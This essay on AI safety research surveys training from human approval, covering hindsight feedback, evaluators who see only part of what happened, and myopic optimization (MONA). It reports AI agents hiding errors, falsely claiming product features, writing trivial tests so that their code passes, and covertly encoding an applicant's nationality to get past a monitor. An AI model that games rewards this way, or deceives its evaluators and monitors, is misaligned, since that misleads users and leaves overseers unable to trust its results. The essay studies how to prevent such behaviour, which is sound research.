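For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with each other. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The fault therefore lay in the reward, not the learning algorithm. But most advice has no answer key or automatic check that could supply such a reward.

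### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A model can learn to mislead even a careful evaluator if he sees only part of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using the example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The evaluator sees only the log, so if it is blank, he can't tell whether the agent never tried to install the program, or tried, failed and hid the error.

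Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −7, because the user finds out about it later. Leaving the program alone is worth 0. An agent that shows its errors earns (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 points on average, and one that hides them earns (10 − 7)/2 = 1.5. But a blank log could mean either that the agent hid a failure or that it left the program alone. If the evaluator thinks only 10 per cent of blank logs come from hidden failures, he values a blank log at −0.7. The agent that hides errors then appears to earn (10 − 0.7)/2 = 4.65, so training favours it. The evaluator's feedback would favour showing errors only if he thought more than about 71 per cent of blank logs came from hidden failures.

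Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF on such feedback leads to whichever policy looks best to the evaluator. If that policy isn't truly the best, and the best one doesn't look best to the evaluator, then the learned policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real performance to avoid being underestimated, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting showing how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan what to do next. Lang and colleagues' proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends in a fixed way on what happened.

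A developer could leave the evaluator's view as it is and correct for what the evaluator is likely to believe. In four toy tests by Lang and colleagues, this led to the best policy three times, once by luck. But the developer has to know what each evaluator infers from a blank log, and sometimes even that isn't enough to determine what the evaluator wants. Showing evaluators more of what happened avoids this guesswork, though when a chat assistant gives advice, most of what they can't see hasn't happened yet.

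### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

Hindsight feedback is a judgement that an evaluator gives after seeing the consequences of an action, real or simulated. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulated consequences to train assistants that give advice. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a simulator, which can be a language model, predicts the result. The evaluator sees the conversation and the predicted result before choosing the better of two interactions. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

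The theory behind the method compares two estimates of how useful a conversation was:

- The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what he believes after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the benefit the simulator predicts, given what the user goes on to do.

An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. But if the simulator ignores the assistant's claims about the world, the assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a decision that turns out better in the simulation. Liang and colleagues conclude that the method works even with an imperfect simulator, because the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. The assistant could still benefit from the simulator's existing errors, for instance by recommending a brand of television that the simulator wrongly predicts will never break.

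They also prove that longer hindsight brings the evaluator's choices closer to those he would make if he saw every consequence. If he sees N steps of consequences, and the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step differ by D, then the difference in return on which he bases his choice is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the error is at most 9 points with no hindsight, about 3.1 with 10 steps of hindsight, and about 0.05 with 50. The formula covers only the consequences the evaluator doesn't see, so it doesn't include errors from a simulator that gets the first N steps wrong.

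In the main experiment, a simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see a table of the features and prices of the three products on offer, while the customer had to ask. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored at most 1, calculated as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

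Training on immediate ratings produced an assistant that customers rated highly but that served them badly. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71 per cent of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, the average rating fell to 0.41 and the customers' score rose to 0.18. When the small assistant model was its own simulator, the score was still 0.12.

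Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of replies from two trained assistants. Each participant rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
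| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopping score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed which assistant was better, but the second ratings made it obvious. The study is good evidence that people's judgements improve once they know the outcome. It doesn't test training on those judgements, because the ratings used for training came from an AI model.

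The shopping task also suits the method unusually well, because the customer lacks only a single fact, which a table supplies. Casper and colleagues consider such gaps in information tractable. Hindsight might also help in the harder case, where an evaluator doesn't understand a strategy. A chess coach who rejects a rook sacrifice could approve of it after watching the next eight moves, even if he couldn't have found it himself. But the simulator would have to play those moves well enough for the attack to succeed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation.

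### When a question is better than an answer

A rater who sees only a clarifying question, like the one about the laptop buyer's budget, may prefer a reply that looks complete. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead label a question by the answers it makes possible. (Knox is also one of the designers of TAMER.)

Suppose five people ask how long a football match lasts. Three mean association football, which takes 90 minutes, and two mean American football, which has 60 minutes of play. Answering "90 minutes" satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody at first, but satisfies all five if the assistant then answers each person correctly. The method simulates those extra turns, scores the direct answer 3/5 and the question 5/5, and trains the model to prefer the question. If the scores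 are equal, it trains the model to prefer the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which human annotators had supplied answers to the different readings. They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many of a system's answers are correct and how many of the answers expected by different users it covers. Three small open models scored 33 to 37 after training on these labels, and 28 to 31 when a standard reward model, trained on ratings of single replies, chose between the same candidate questions. The comparison favours looking ahead, although the standard reward model was trained on other data, not on ratings of these questions.

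These models asked a question every time. A version that could choose between asking and answering scored only 24 to 29, compared with 21 to 25 for models that always answered directly. With one of the three models, this version's decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for random decisions. So the training was better at teaching models to ask useful questions than at teaching them when to ask.

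The simulated users knew which answer they wanted and replied accordingly, and each conversation allowed only one clarifying question. Real users may not know what they want until they see a draft. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model for longer conversations of this sort. They score each reply by simulating several ways in which the conversation might continue and averaging the results:

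score of a reply = average of R*(whole conversation),

where

R* = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score.

Length is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for it. The judge is a language model that rates how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, who has a goal in mind but doesn't state all of it. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the simulation stops after a few turns.

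In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies a program straight away but adds steps the user doesn't want, such as deleting common words. Another asks how the user wants the text handled. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program. In the simulated conversations, the program failed and the question led to a working program, so the question got the higher score.

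The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the same model under instructions to ask questions when needed.

| Task | Measure of success | Model with instructions | Model trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | similarity to a target article (out of 100) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming | programs that pass the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
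| Hard mathematics problems | correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that this trained model improved task performance by an average of 18.5 per cent, though in absolute terms the gains are a few points from a low starting level. Conversations also became shorter, and an AI judge rated them as much more interactive. On the writing task, looking ahead one to three turns worked better than using the same kind of reward with no simulated future, which is more direct evidence that looking ahead itself helped.

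The trained model also asked more unnecessary clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training. But it answered 72 per cent of the unambiguous ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

In a study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original one, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while ratings of the trained model rose. The simulated users were therefore realistic enough for the training to benefit real ones. But participants rated the assistant as soon as they finished, so the study didn't measure later outcomes, such as whether a personal statement helped someone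 get a university place.

### Comparing whole conversations

Another option is to let the conversation finish and then ask evaluators which of two complete conversations was better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* explains why rating each turn separately can mislead. A seller who opens with a very high price may seem to have made a mistake, but the price could be part of a strategy that ends in a good sale. Evaluators who compare whole conversations don't need to judge the opening price separately, because the learning algorithm assigns credit to the individual turns.

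The researchers tested the idea with a simulated teacher and student. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know which. Google's Gemini judged the lessons. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- The judge saw two possible replies from the teacher and estimated which would be better for the rest of the lesson.
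- A simulation continued the lesson after each reply, and the judge compared the completed lessons to decide which reply was better.
- The judge compared two complete lessons from the start.

With ordinary RLHF, teachers trained on complete lessons won about 60 per cent of comparisons against either of the others. An algorithm designed for whole-conversation preferences raised this to about 64 per cent. A second judge, Gemini itself, chose teachers trained by RLHF on complete lessons over those trained on the judge's estimates 55 per cent of the time for a small model and 82 per cent for a larger one. No people took part as teachers, students or judges.

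The second kind of feedback showed the judge how the lesson would continue, but it did no better than the first. This counts against the assumption that hindsight always helps. The researchers suggest that a forecast of the lesson goes out of date as training changes the teacher. A question that was useless to a teacher who ignored the reply might be valuable to one who had learned to use it, but training would still penalize the question based on the old comparison. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by running new simulations with the current model during training. On all three of their tasks, this version did slightly better than one trained only on earlier simulations.

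### Consequences that take months

These conversations end within minutes, but some effects of using an assistant may take months or years to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on immediate preferences and neglects such effects. A user may like an assistant that does her thinking for her and takes her side in every quarrel. Over time, she might lose skills, find other people more tiresome or come to depend on the assistant emotionally. A year-long study cited in the paper found that cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise.

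Denton and colleagues also review evidence that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have some social contacts, and that carefully designed tools can support learning. They don't attribute all the harms to training. They make a good case that immediate ratings miss important effects, but they don't test a way of training on those effects.

*Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, proposes that providers offer an opt-in mode for users who want help with their long-term goals. This mode would reward the model for later results, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. To avoid paternalism, the model would give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it. The paper cites a 2025 study in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but were no better off for it.

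Rewarding such results requires either waiting for them or using a simulator that can predict what will happen to a person. Suppose a developer asks users after three months whether they regret a decision. It could collect 10,000 answers at once, matching the number of comparisons Liang and colleagues had for training, but they would all concern advice from a model that was three months old. Four rounds of improvement would take a year. Much else would also have happened to the users in those three months, so any one answer would be weak evidence about the advice.

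A simulator could produce the same number of answers in a day. For the shopping assistant, it only had to determine whether a television had a certain feature. Evaluating advice about leaving a job would require predicting how the user would fare in the next job and how she would have fared in the old one. Even the prediction about the next job would take months to check.

### Results that only look good

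Hindsight feedback still depends on what the evaluator sees. If an agent can influence how the consequences appear, hindsight feedback rewards it for making them look good. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and tells him they are growing when they aren't. They left such cases out of their proofs by assuming that the agent can't directly affect what the evaluator sees.

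A separate simulator gives some protection because it works out the consequences without relying on the assistant's claims about them, but it protects only against the consequences it shows. An assistant that recommends a television with the right resolution gets a good hindsight rating even if the set breaks a year later. Simulating another year would expose that fault, but every simulation has to end at some point, and evaluators won't see what happens after that.

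Real users offer less protection, since the assistant may talk to them throughout the waiting period. If its reward depends on whether they feel regret after three months, it could help them decide well, but it could also lower their expectations or persuade them that a bad result was unavoidable. An assistant that learned only from immediate ratings would have no reason to influence a rating three months away, so a longer horizon creates both the useful incentive and the harmful one. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, reward hacking returned when approval depended on observed outcomes.

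Hindsight training succeeded in tests where the assistants had little opportunity to disguise their results, so its successes don't resolve this objection. In the shopping task, a fixed table determined whether a purchase was suitable. Wu and colleagues measured success against target articles, program tests and known solutions, although their AI judge's score for engagement was easier to influence. People can check on an AI that manages their savings by asking the bank for the balance, but someone who left a job on an assistant's advice has no comparable record to consult and may end up asking the assistant whether the decision was right.

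## Is the ceiling a useful safety limit?

Rewarding an agent for outcomes gives it an incentive to make them look good. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed accepting the ceiling to remove that incentive. Other safety approaches try to widen the range of strategies that people can evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues explain that their approach instead keeps the agent within that range, which might prevent harmful strategies that nobody would have noticed.

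Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly their evaluator would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and take the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whichever action best achieves some outcome.

Suppose a company wants an agent to raise its profits. A goal-directed agent might find that fraud is profitable, and that hiding the fraud is even more profitable because an investigation would cost money. An approval-directed agent would commit or hide fraud only if it expected the evaluator to rate that action highly.

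Christiano also expects mistakes to "fail gracefully". An apathetic evaluator who rates actions superficially would get a half-hearted agent, and people would soon notice the problem, unless the evaluator had approved of actions that concealed it. If the agent turned out to be cleverer than expected, some of its ability would go unused. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

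His third argument is that developers could improve the evaluator and the agent together. They could start with a simple agent and an ordinary person, then use better agents to help the person judge. An approval-directed agent would accept a more capable evaluator or changes to its own design if its current evaluator approved.

Farquhar and colleagues have since proved a version of the claim about distant goals. Myopic training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well. Christiano concedes that an evaluator may overrate an action he doesn't understand, and that an agent looking for high ratings may find such an action.

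The agent's room for such tricks depends on what counts as one action. If it has 10 options at each step, it can search 100,000 five-step plans for one the evaluator overrates, but only 10 single actions. But if a single action can be a page of text, the agent can mislead the evaluator within one step.

### What the evaluator gives up by not waiting

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training sacrifices a lot of performance for little safety. In one of his examples, an agent sends an email. Under myopic training, the evaluator has to decide immediately whether the email was good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the evaluator can give a reward of zero at first, wait for the answer, and then reward or penalize the agent. The algorithm attributes that later reward or penalty to the email. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed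 to understand the merit of each move in advance.

He accepts that this handicap matters less for plans that take decades, because nobody can wait that long to give feedback. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the research organisation Ought, lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as tasks for which developers have no outcomes to train on, and recommends supervising the steps of the reasoning instead. For such tasks the ceiling is only a small handicap, because there is no outcome reward that could do better.

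Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied to Ngo that an evaluator could watch a whole sequence of actions and then score each one. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. For example, the evaluator could wait for the reply to an email before scoring the email, but training would still reinforce the email only by its own score.

Semi-myopia, like other hindsight feedback, gives the evaluator more information but also gives the agent a reason to mislead him. Suppose an agent spends ten steps making a failed project look like a success. If the evaluator sees the apparent success before he scores anything, he will approve of all ten steps. Training then reinforces them much as it would if the algorithm had passed a reward for success back to each step. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps should score the agent's actions before it has taken that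 many.

Whether semi-myopia counts as myopic depends on the definition. The training rule is myopic, but the feedback depends on later events, and the feedback matters more for safety. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval based on observed consequences. Shah has since allowed a small exception for agents that use a computer. He would let the evaluator see the page that a click opens, because this seems safe and would prevent silly mistakes.

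### Turning approval into a reward

Ngo also argues that myopic training is not inherently safer, because any set of approval scores can be turned into rewards that favour the same behaviour. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to, the equivalent reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula takes the evaluator's estimate of everything that will follow from an action and subtracts the part still to come.

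In the A/B task, a perfect evaluator gives sacrificing an approval score of 9 and pressing on, the best move in B, a score of 10. With γ = 1, the formula gives sacrificing a reward of 9 − 10 = −1, which is its true immediate reward. The other three actions end the task, so their rewards equal their approval scores.

The conversion also preserves an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose he scores holding 3, sacrificing 1, retreating 2 and pressing on 0. The formula gives sacrificing a reward of 1 − 2 = −1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. An agent that adds up these rewards gets 3 for holding and −1 + 2 = 1 for sacrificing and then retreating. It therefore holds, as it would under myopic training, so the conversion by itself doesn't raise the ceiling.

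Shah asked why anyone would convert approval into reward, since the evaluator has already worked out which action is best and the conversion makes the agent work it out again. Ngo agrees that the conversion alone makes training harder, but he sees an advantage in what the evaluator can do afterwards. For example, if pressing on turns out to earn 10, the evaluator can raise the reward for it, which would lead the agent to sacrifice. But this correction relies on an observed outcome, which an agent might be able to fake.

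The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its feedback, as Ngo acknowledges. If the agent can raise its own score at some later step, long-horizon training teaches it to head for that step, while myopic training gives it no systematic reason to. Ngo doubted that an agent would stumble on a way to tamper with its training code, and thought that one that tampered deliberately would already have the intentions developers need to prevent. His doubt about accidental tampering is less reassuring for language models, which can often read and write code before reinforcement learning begins, than for agents that start with random moves.

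One commenter objected that the formula works even for random scores. An agent that follows random scores maximises some reward, but that is no reason to expect it to seek power. So an equivalent reward always exists, but it may look nothing like the rewards developers would write, and it needn't carry the same dangers.

Ngo and Shah agree that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, because an agent may have to look ahead to predict its evaluator's score. Another participant realised during the debate that he had been defending myopic thinking while Ngo was criticising myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues likewise promise only to remove an incentive. A model might still pursue long-term plans because of a "character" its developers gave it by other means.

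### Are mistakes in approval less dangerous?

Shah's main argument for myopic training is that a small error in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while a small error in approval probably won't. Money, influence and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that maximises a simple reward may learn to seek them.

Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. An evaluator who approves of whatever he expects to lead to more berries will also approve of the agent gaining power. Shah replied that the evaluator would disapprove once he saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo said that an equally watchful person could penalize the same behaviour through rewards. Shah's position therefore depends on the empirical claim that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

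Knox and Stone's experiments support him, since their trainers' praise worked better as a judgment of each move than as a reward to be added up. However, those trainers knew which moves were right. Ngo accepts that approval is more natural for tasks like these, but he expects rewards to be much easier to give when an agent must find strategies that nobody knows.

A little undeserved praise at every step can change a myopic agent's choice only between actions with nearly equal scores, while a far-sighted agent adds up the praise across steps. But small errors were enough to make a one-step agent pay the toll every time in the two-road task by Sun and colleagues. And an evaluator who wrongly approves a single action, such as giving the agent control of a bank account, may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

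*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) is a small test of Christiano's prediction that mistakes will make an agent useless rather than harmful. In this grid game, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. With perfect approval scores, the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. With approval from a learned model, the agent in the best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This result fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak because the agent seems to have been poorly trained and may not have learned how to cheat.

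### Misled by an imagined future

Ngo's best-known objection concerns an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator has to imagine the rest of the book. If he imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade him, and he gives the first paragraph a higher score. Training then reinforces the planning behind that paragraph, although he has read only that paragraph.

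He might not be able to imagine the book in that much detail. But then, Ngo argues, he can't reward other plans that depend on details either. To approve of the right bolts for a rocket, an evaluator has to foresee months in advance which bolts it will need. Ngo thinks it unlikely that someone could predict well enough to supervise building a rocket but not well enough to fall for propaganda.

Filan put this objection to Lindner, who helped design MONA, in a 2025 podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner accepted that the manipulative author could be an optimal policy under myopic training, but he doubted that training would find it, because the agent would already have to be planning the manipulation.

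Filan then described how training might get there in small steps. An agent makes chemicals for a person to assess, and one of them happens to make people slightly woozy and content. The evaluator imagines enjoying it and rating it well later, so he rates it well now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions. Lindner had no answer to this story, though he thought such coincidences improbable. He also pointed out that forecasting has an advantage, because someone who foresees that he will approve of a drug after taking it can be suspicious of that approval, whereas someone who rates it afterwards has already taken it.

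Filan concluded that the danger arises when an evaluator foresees that a scheme will pay off but not that it will do so through fraud. An evaluator who foresees the fraud will reject the scheme, and one who doesn't foresee the profit has no reason to approve it. A fraudulent scheme might get through when an agent proposes to hand a task to another company, and the evaluator correctly expects that company to meet its target but can't predict how.

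An evaluator who gets better at forecasting can become less safe. Suppose he foresees the payoff of 10 per cent of harmful schemes and spots the harm in half of those. He approves of the rest, which is 5 per cent of all harmful schemes. If a forecasting tool lets him foresee the payoff of 90 per cent, but he still spots the harm in only half of those, he approves of 45 per cent. If the tool also helps him spot the harm in 95 per cent of the schemes whose payoff he foresees, he approves of only 4.5 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues warn of this problem with prediction markets, where traders bet on results. The price may show that an action will earn a high reward without showing that it does so by cheating.

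Lindner thinks evaluators will rarely be in the middle zone, while Filan thinks they could end up there in several ways. Nobody has measured how often evaluators are in that zone.

### Keeping the evaluator ahead

Shah doesn't think the ceiling has to stay at human level. If AI systems help a person to judge, the two together may recognise strategies that the person alone would miss. An agent could then be superhuman and still less capable than its evaluator. It would be useful because it is faster and needs fewer resources than the assisted evaluator. Christiano notes that if an evaluation takes ten times the resources of an action, it has to be needed for fewer than one action in ten. Shah concedes that if the agent does surpass its evaluator, myopic training may be little better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

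Even an evaluator with AI help may lack knowledge that the agent has picked up from its training data. Christiano considers an action that reliably works for reasons that are very hard to discover. A chess program trained on millions of games might favour a certain pawn structure because it tends to win, and be unable to explain the choice any further. If the coach approves only of moves he understands, the program can't use what it has learned. If he approves because such moves have worked before, he is relying on outcomes again, and they may hide a flaw that the program has detected. Christiano's example is a security system that gets a high reward when its owner sees no sign of an attack, and learns to disable whatever would have revealed one.

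This can happen even if the evaluator never waits to see an action's outcome, because his forecasts draw on past outcomes. Christiano thinks evaluators need to reason this way, because an agent trained without such reasoning would fall behind its competitors.

How much the ceiling lowers performance is easier to test. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an agent trained their way would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn AlphaGo's move 37. Filan is less sure, because the professionals who saw the move took it seriously, and he suspects a top player of the time might have scored it highly. He proposed training a Go program myopically, with approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expects that myopic training with good feedback could reach a significantly superhuman level. We would learn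 little about safety from this experiment, however, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and so leave almost no room for a mistaken reward.

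## Can a far-sighted evaluator guide a short-sighted learner?

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") to put Christiano's proposal into practice and tested it in three experiments. The agent learns from one step at a time, and the foresight comes from the evaluator's approval.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Blocking a security camera, for example, increases the return only if the agent later does something the camera would have recorded. MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Farquhar and colleagues still consider preventing the multi-step kind progress, because a single action usually does less damage than a long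 plan.

### What the learner maximises

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected return. MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the evaluator's approval. In practice, developers cut each recorded attempt at a task into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and then run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

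The proof that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards uses a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. By a known result about such diagrams, the agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximise every later reward, and the chains to those rewards pass through every later state. In MONA, the agent tries to maximise only the present reward and the present approval, and no chain to either passes through a later state.

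If the evaluator waits to see what happens before scoring an action, the approval depends on later states, and the learner again has an incentive to influence those states. This is why MONA rules out approval based on observed consequences.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment models a case where developers need an agent's help to evaluate its work. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then writes the program. Another copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests cover. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

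The researchers trained agents ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using identical rewards. The two methods differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same easy test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote a test using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. On average, MONA earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

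The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose easy tests lower the test score from 0.9 to 0.7 but raise the share of tests the program passes from 0.6 to 1. An ordinary agent loses 0.02 points on the tests and gains 0.4 on the program, so it learns to write easy tests. When a MONA agent chooses its tests, training counts only the test score, which is 0.9 for the better tests and 0.7 for the easy ones, so it learns to write the better ones.

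Filan asked what happens if the two scores are equal, since an easy test can be perfectly correct. MONA would then give the agent no reason to avoid easy tests, which are also the simplest to write. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although nobody had told it to, and that a human evaluator would also find ten identical tests odd. The researchers didn't try scoring correctness alone. MONA removes the later reward for easy tests, but something else has to lead the agent to write good ones, either the evaluator's preferences or the model's initial habits.

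In this experiment, the evaluator was also stronger than the agent, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is the reverse of the situation they designed MONA for. Gemini was already so good at these problems that training would have taught it little, so the researchers told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They did not give the evaluator this instruction.

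### Hiding a forbidden reason

In the second experiment, the same model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after reading only its own summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducts points if the summary refers to it. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and one that relies on nationality can average 1.

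The researchers trained five agents with each method. Those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, although the monitor deducted almost nothing. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary without mentioning it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that their decisions depended on it. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality barely affected their scores.

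In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's effect, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality covertly. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried doing so openly. In DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that training on a monitor's verdicts could lead an AI system to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The accident suggests that keeping the monitor out of training may not be enough to prevent such hiding.

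Filan was puzzled that MONA worked here, because a summary might carry traces of nationality by accident, and training would then reward the agent for using them in the loan decision. Lindner thought this might happen with stronger training. He added that a single yes-or-no fact is much easier to leak by accident than anything more complicated.

Filan also asked how the MONA agent could decide well when nothing rewarded it for putting useful information in the summary. Lindner answered that the applications were short enough for the agent to repeat most of the relevant facts. He would expect worse decisions if the applications were long and the summary's length were limited. An evaluator could counter this by also approving of summaries that seem complete.

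Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including encoding their spending limits in the amounts they bid. But they ended up bidding competitively under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

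### How far ahead can the learner safely look?

The third experiment uses the camera game from the previous section, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice if it first blocks the camera. The grid has 16 cells and two boxes, and a game lasts at most 50 moves. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. Even if cheating takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses only 0.2 points and gains 1, so any agent that looks far enough ahead has reason to cheat.

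The researchers based the approval on how well a policy that pushes in only one box would do from the next position. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because it doesn't help such a policy. The sacrifice in the A/B task earned little approval for the same reason.

In this game, the researchers varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps and added random errors to the approval. When the approval was accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. Agents began to cheat once their horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second box. When the approval was inaccurate, agents needed a longer horizon to play competently, because they had to work out more for themselves.

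Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour when the approval was noisy. More noise raised the shortest horizon at which the agent was competent, but hardly changed the horizon at which it began to cheat, so the safe range shrank. He had expected noise to do much more harm.

Several variations of the game help to explain these results:

- When the agent got no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval.
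- When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons were safe. Unfortunately, developers who don't know about a trick can't tell how many steps it takes.
- When training began with an agent that always cheated, MONA taught it to stop, in about as many steps as it took to train an agent from scratch. MONA therefore changes which behaviour training rewards, as well as which behaviour the agent happens to try.

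Filan objected that people's errors, unlike random noise, follow patterns. Lindner agreed that random noise is "pretty benign", because it is unlikely to steer an agent into a subtle trick. An evaluator who consistently overrated actions that set up a reward hack would be more dangerous. The experiment didn't include such errors. Lindner doubts they are common and hopes people will correct their biases when someone points them out.

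### Approval based on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. They repeated the loan experiment with an unchanging copy of the model, which read each summary and decided on the loan. The approval the agent received for a summary was the reward that the copy's decision earned. The agent still learned from one step at a time, and it couldn't coordinate with its later self, because the copy made the decision.

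Reward hacking came back anyway. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the copy towards the profitable decision, and changing an applicant's nationality once again changed the results. A one-step horizon therefore doesn't protect against a plan that another agent will complete.

The paper lists six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies each to the coach who has to score a rook sacrifice.

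| How the evaluator arrives at a score | What the chess coach would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how well he could finish the task himself | Imagine playing on from the position himself | Gives no credit for plans he couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Imagine his pupil playing on | Gives no credit for plans whose merit he can't see |
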